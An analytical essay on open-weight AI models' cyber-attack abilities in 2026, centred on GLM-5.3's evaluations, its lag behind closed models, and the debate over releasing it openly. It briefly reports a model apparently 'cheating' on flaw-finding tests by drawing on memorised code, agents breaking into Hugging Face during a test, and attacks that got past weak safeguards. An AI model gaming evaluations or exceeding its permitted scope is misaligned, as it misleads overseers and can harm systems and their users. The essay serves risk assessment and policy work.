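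The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two closed models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had shown some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing in 2023. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks in full, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The research group Epoch AI was more reserved in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but thought its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

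Open models were improving at the same time. The Beijing company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose weights were due at the end of July, did even better in CAISI's tests.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before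 using their most capable hacking models.

The reporters Baptista and Chen wrote that Z.ai screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and trains the model to refuse malicious tasks. The first two protections work only when Z.ai or another careful company runs the model. The delay therefore gave a few partners two weeks to prepare but did little to control how people used the model after downloading it.

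### Exploits for known flaws

On 17 September CAISI published its assessment and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. It put the model about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Anthropic's report followed on 29 September. GLM-5.3 had produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), against 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview, according to *GLM-5.3*, a post on a web-hosting company's blog (Blanco, 2026). Chance could easily produce a gap of six successes. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 6 percentage points in favour of Mythos Preview to 3 points in favour of GLM-5.3. The interval should be wider if the models made several attempts at the same flaws. Anthropic also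 found that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak and that the attacks that defeated them failed against safeguarded Claude models.

Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in finding that open release is dangerous. But the main result is also awkward for the company, because a free download nearly equalled a model Anthropic had treated as exceptional five months earlier. Government testers, who don't sell models, also found a large improvement.

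One of them was Japan's AI Safety Institute. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the institute's 30 October report in detail in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on known flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model writes attack code and submits it to a grading tool, which runs the code and records what it achieved. Full control, meaning the attacker can run any code they like, earns 16 points.

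| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks reaching the top level | Tasks reaching at least the middle level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

GLM-5.3 gained full control in seven of its eight top-level results. All 41 tasks cost an estimated $679, or about $85 per top-level result.

The institute nearly reported that GLM-5.3 scored well below its predecessor. The model averaged only 0.61 points in the first run because it submitted nothing for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. The testers then changed three settings that controlled how the software around the model handled its earlier reasoning, and the score rose more than thirteenfold. They could not say which change mattered most. A low score on a test like this is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless, particularly when attackers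 can adjust the settings of their own copy for as long as they like.

CAISI scored GLM-5.3 higher on the same benchmark, at about 9.8, because it counted the best of three tries at each task. The best of three may be closer to what an attacker could do, since anyone with the weights can retry in private. A user who repeatedly asks a closed model for exploits risks losing their account.

Neither agency showed that GLM-5.3 can take over an ordinary person's browser. The tests ran V8 by itself, without the sandbox that confines a successful attack in a real browser. The flaws were also public, so the model's training data may have included analyses of them or even finished exploits.

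### Attacks in several stages

An intruder usually has to do more than exploit one flaw. Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover from failures. It completed three of the attacks at least once and refused none of the 13, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. In those three, the model used a foothold in one application to reach internal services and coordinated work across several machines.

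Irregular's best result for an open-weight model was three of 13 scenarios, while OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. AsiaOne notes that the tests were not identical, but the choice of scenarios alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code memorized from training. This makes the test easier than real work, because a model that has memorized the original program can detect the altered lines. When a flaw has been in the program from the beginning, there is no clean version to memorize. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so the problem affects most tests of this kind and is not specific to GLM-5.3.

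### How to estimate a lag

Researchers measure how far open models trail closed ones by giving both the same tests and counting the months between the release of an open model and that of a closed model that scored about as well. AISI did this in July 2026 with 70 short tasks, ranging from work for technically minded beginners to work for experts with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier.

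AISI then used simulated company networks. One has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on these networks as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. AISI considers this second figure weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model may also stall on a network because it loses track of a long job rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

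| Measured by | Open model | Closed models at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Leading US systems | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models | 6 to 7 months |

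Epoch AI's figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses an index of cyber ability. It looks considerably longer than CAISI's for the same model, but some of the difference may come from the starting date. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise Epoch's result in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October and compare GLM-5.3 with the best closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which means late March to late April. Four months before the release of GLM-5.3's weights is also late April. The two organisations may therefore agree on which closed models GLM-5.3 equals and disagree only on whether to count back from its release or from the day of the comparison.

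Another method rates each task by how long it takes a human professional. A study using 291 tasks, with time estimates from ten offensive-security professionals, found that the earlier GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind, according to 4o4-ai's summary of the newsletter *Import AI*.

These lags change over time. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by the following summer. The lag also depends on the skill. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that, for AI in general, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

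In 2024 commenters told NTIA that its "policymaking runway" might last six months to two years. For cyberattacks it has turned out to be six months or less. A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much more a closed model can do. AISI warned in July that its figures did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that closed ones had made in April. By the end of August, GLM-5.3 had more or less repeated that jump in building exploits.

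### The 2024 example with 2026 evidence

Kapoor and colleagues' framework begins by identifying the threat. In 2024 that meant attackers using an open model to search for flaws. In 2026 an open model can also write the exploit and carry out parts of the intrusion. Criminal groups with some technical knowledge and a few thousand dollars probably gain most from this, and states with skilled hackers probably gain least. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts the model's size at 320 billion parameters, while eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes a 700-billion-parameter base model. At either size it won't run on an ordinary laptop, but anyone can rent suitable hardware.

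The existing risk, the second step, is high even without GLM-5.3. Security analyst Sanabria (2026) argued in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that opportunistic attackers hardly need new flaws, because they can still get in through flaws that are years old. Even without models like Mythos, skilled researchers could find many of the bugs those models were finding, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

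The most important existing defence is still to fix flaws and send users the update. Epoch AI tested a weakness in this process. Firefox's developers, like those of other open-source programs, publish the code of a fix before most users receive it, and the fix shows where the flaw was. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. The test was controlled, but Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, 11 November).

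The fourth step, evidence of marginal risk, depends on the baseline.

Compared with internet search and older hacking tools, GLM-5.3 adds a lot for someone who cannot write exploits. Search can turn up a finished exploit for a well-known flaw, so the ExploitBench results may exaggerate the gain. Search is much less likely to help someone exploit a flaw that developers patched last week, which makes the Firefox result stronger evidence. But all these tests ran the model on its own, with no comparison group of people using ordinary tools, so they don't measure uplift.

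Marginal risk is harder to measure against a safeguarded closed model. GLM-5.3 adds nearly everything it can do if the closed model's safeguards hold, as Claude's did in Anthropic's tests, but much less if attackers can get past them. Real attackers have used closed models, including Claude, so the actual amount is somewhere in between. OpenAI's gpt-oss study used the most demanding version of this comparison, a closed model without refusals. By that standard GLM-5.3 adds nothing, because Astra is far more capable. But hardly any attacker has an unguarded Astra, so this comparison is a better measure of how far GLM-5.3 lags behind than of the effect of its release.

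The third baseline is the open models that people already had. GLM-5.3 reached the top level on eight of Japan's tasks, while GLM-5.2 reached it on none. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 points out of 16, or 61%, after giving Kimi K3 32%. CAISI may not have used identical procedures for the two models. Critics feared that small increases would add up unnoticed, but this difference was large and appeared within about a month, so a regulator with a moving baseline would have seen it.

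GLM-5.3 therefore appears to meet all three of NTIA's conditions for a marginal risk in building exploits. The next open model of similar ability will add very little marginal risk, because GLM-5.3 is already available.

### Do defenders still have better tools?

The fifth step is to assess how defences could improve. The low rating given in 2024 relied heavily on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Defenders still had an advantage in capability in the autumn of 2026. The strongest models were closed, and a company could use one to test its own systems several months before attackers had an open equivalent.

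Access was less even, because Glasswing covered selected organisations and a volunteer who maintains a widely used program might have had only the tools available to the public. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only through a few closed providers. In June the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the next day. An open model may have been the better tool at that point for a defender outside the United States.

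The low price also makes wide use by both attackers and defenders more likely. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A small firm that could not afford to have experts search its software for flaws can now run many such tests, and so can a small criminal group.

Restricting Mythos Preview gave Glasswing's members roughly 20 weeks before GLM-5.3's weights became public. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders in the programme found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Measuring what the restricted model added would require subtracting the flaws that the same people would have found with other tools. Epoch AI's doubts about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws suggest that these could be a substantial share. The figure also doesn't measure how many flaws were fixed on users' machines.

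Each published fix shows attackers where to look, and the Firefox test suggests that an open model shortens the time they need to use that information. A wave of fixes can therefore increase the danger for a few days or weeks, even though it reduces the danger in the long run. Software makers can respond by delivering fixes faster, but hospitals and factories often can't install them at once because an update may interrupt equipment that people need.

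Even so, the defenders' head start was probably worth having. If Anthropic had put an unguarded Mythos Preview on sale in April, attackers would have had the same ability 20 weeks earlier and defenders would have had no lead. It is less clear how much worse a safeguarded public release would have been. The restriction did not delay GLM-5.3, which Z.ai built and published on its own schedule.

The framework's last step concerns assumptions. Large, well-connected organisations still have better access, with a lead of months. Defenders have invested in using that access, at least in part. Glasswing is one example, but in October the people who respond to cyberattacks were working under strain. The assumption that better models would not upset the balance between attack and defence is now doubtful for the period between a fix's release and its installation.

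"Low" is no longer a defensible rating for the marginal risk of open models in exploiting known flaws, at least for a model that advances as far as GLM-5.3 did. The evidence is weaker for discovering unknown flaws, which was the subject of the 2024 example. Japan's tests used known flaws, Irregular's results depended partly on memory, and the Firefox exploits started from published fixes. "Unclear" is a better rating for that risk, and the original rating applied only to early 2024.

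### Attacks on record

Recorded harm had not kept pace with measured ability. As of 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to a post by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that Blanco summarises. In mid-September Sanabria had seen no increase in attacks that use previously unknown flaws, but he had seen attackers using AI where it already worked well, to polish phishing messages, copy websites and carry out some steps of an intrusion.

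Some attackers use open-weight models. According to 日本時事新聞, Japan's institute mentions reports of intruders who took over cloud accounts and ran open models there. This gives them free computing power and privacy. Like the earlier case in which criminals apparently used Llama 2, these reports are evidence that attackers use open models, but they don't establish whether a closed model would have worked as well.

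The best-known attacks run by AI involved closed models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which the attackers used Claude, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. It also mentions suspected Chinese operators who reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August, but it does not connect that operation to an open-weight model.

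In October, a run of serious flaws in widely used software, including the programming language PHP, led people to call the month "Black October". The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) that security researchers had found the PHP flaws in audits using closed models from OpenAI and Google. The episode is evidence that AI now finds important flaws, but not that open-weight models caused the trouble.

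The lack of attributed attacks is some reassurance. A large wave of successful break-ins would have been hard to miss, whatever model was behind it. This absence is much weaker evidence about smaller or quieter attacks, because an exploit usually carries no sign of which model wrote it. Criminals also take time to adopt new tools, and five or six weeks is a short time to watch for attacks.

Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, gives a reason to expect attackers to use open models more than the record shows. He argues that no single task holds criminals back, so a private assistant that helps with all their tasks matters more than one spectacular ability. On this view, an attacker might prefer a weaker open model to a stronger closed one, whose owner can watch and intervene. The attackers Sanabria describes, who avoid extra work, would adopt such an assistant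 quickly once it saved them effort.

### The dispute over open release

The argument began on 17 August, before GLM-5.3's weights were released, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models whose cyber skills are at or near the state of the art. In September Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, argued that GLM-5.3's weak protections gave attackers considerably more power, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too. Both companies sell closed models. Z.ai has the opposite interest, since an open model attracts users whom closed American models exclude or charge more.

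Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, was the most prominent sceptic to change tone during the autumn. On 6 October he thought the absence of serious attributed attacks weakened the case for banning open models. On 30 October, after the wave of disclosures, Lambert (2026) asked in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* whether he had misjudged the danger. His best guess was that work to repair the internet's software had sped up out of public view, and he read reports of overstretched response teams as a sign of "the system working".

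The two sides are partly answering different questions. Anthropic's evidence concerns what GLM-5.3 can do and how easily people can misuse it, and several independent tests support it. Lambert's first argument concerned damage that has already happened, and he was right based on the public record of early October. Someone who accepts both still has to decide whether to act before damage appears. The case for acting early is strong for open weights, but it supports testing and delay before release more than a general ban. A ban would also take the tools from the defenders whom Glasswing left out.

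Governments responded mainly by testing the models. CAISI and the British and Japanese institutes now test major open models within weeks or months of release, which is closer to the monitoring NTIA wanted than anything available in 2024. The institutes have not tied their results to thresholds at which a government must act. Their testing can also lag behind new releases. Japan's institute reported on 2 October that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open models only to a limited extent, but it had tested GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 had already been public for about a month.

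Meanwhile, the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose between the American and Chinese AI camps, according to a Reuters report cited in Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Such a plan might reduce official use of Chinese models abroad, but it would do little to stop an attacker who has already downloaded one.

The Japanese institute proposed that companies add the results of AI tests to the information they use when deciding which flaws to fix first. If a model has produced a working exploit for a flaw, a company would check whether it runs the affected version, whether outsiders can reach that software and whether it has installed the fix. The institute has not tested whether this improves decisions, and it warns companies not to postpone a repair merely because a model failed to exploit the flaw.
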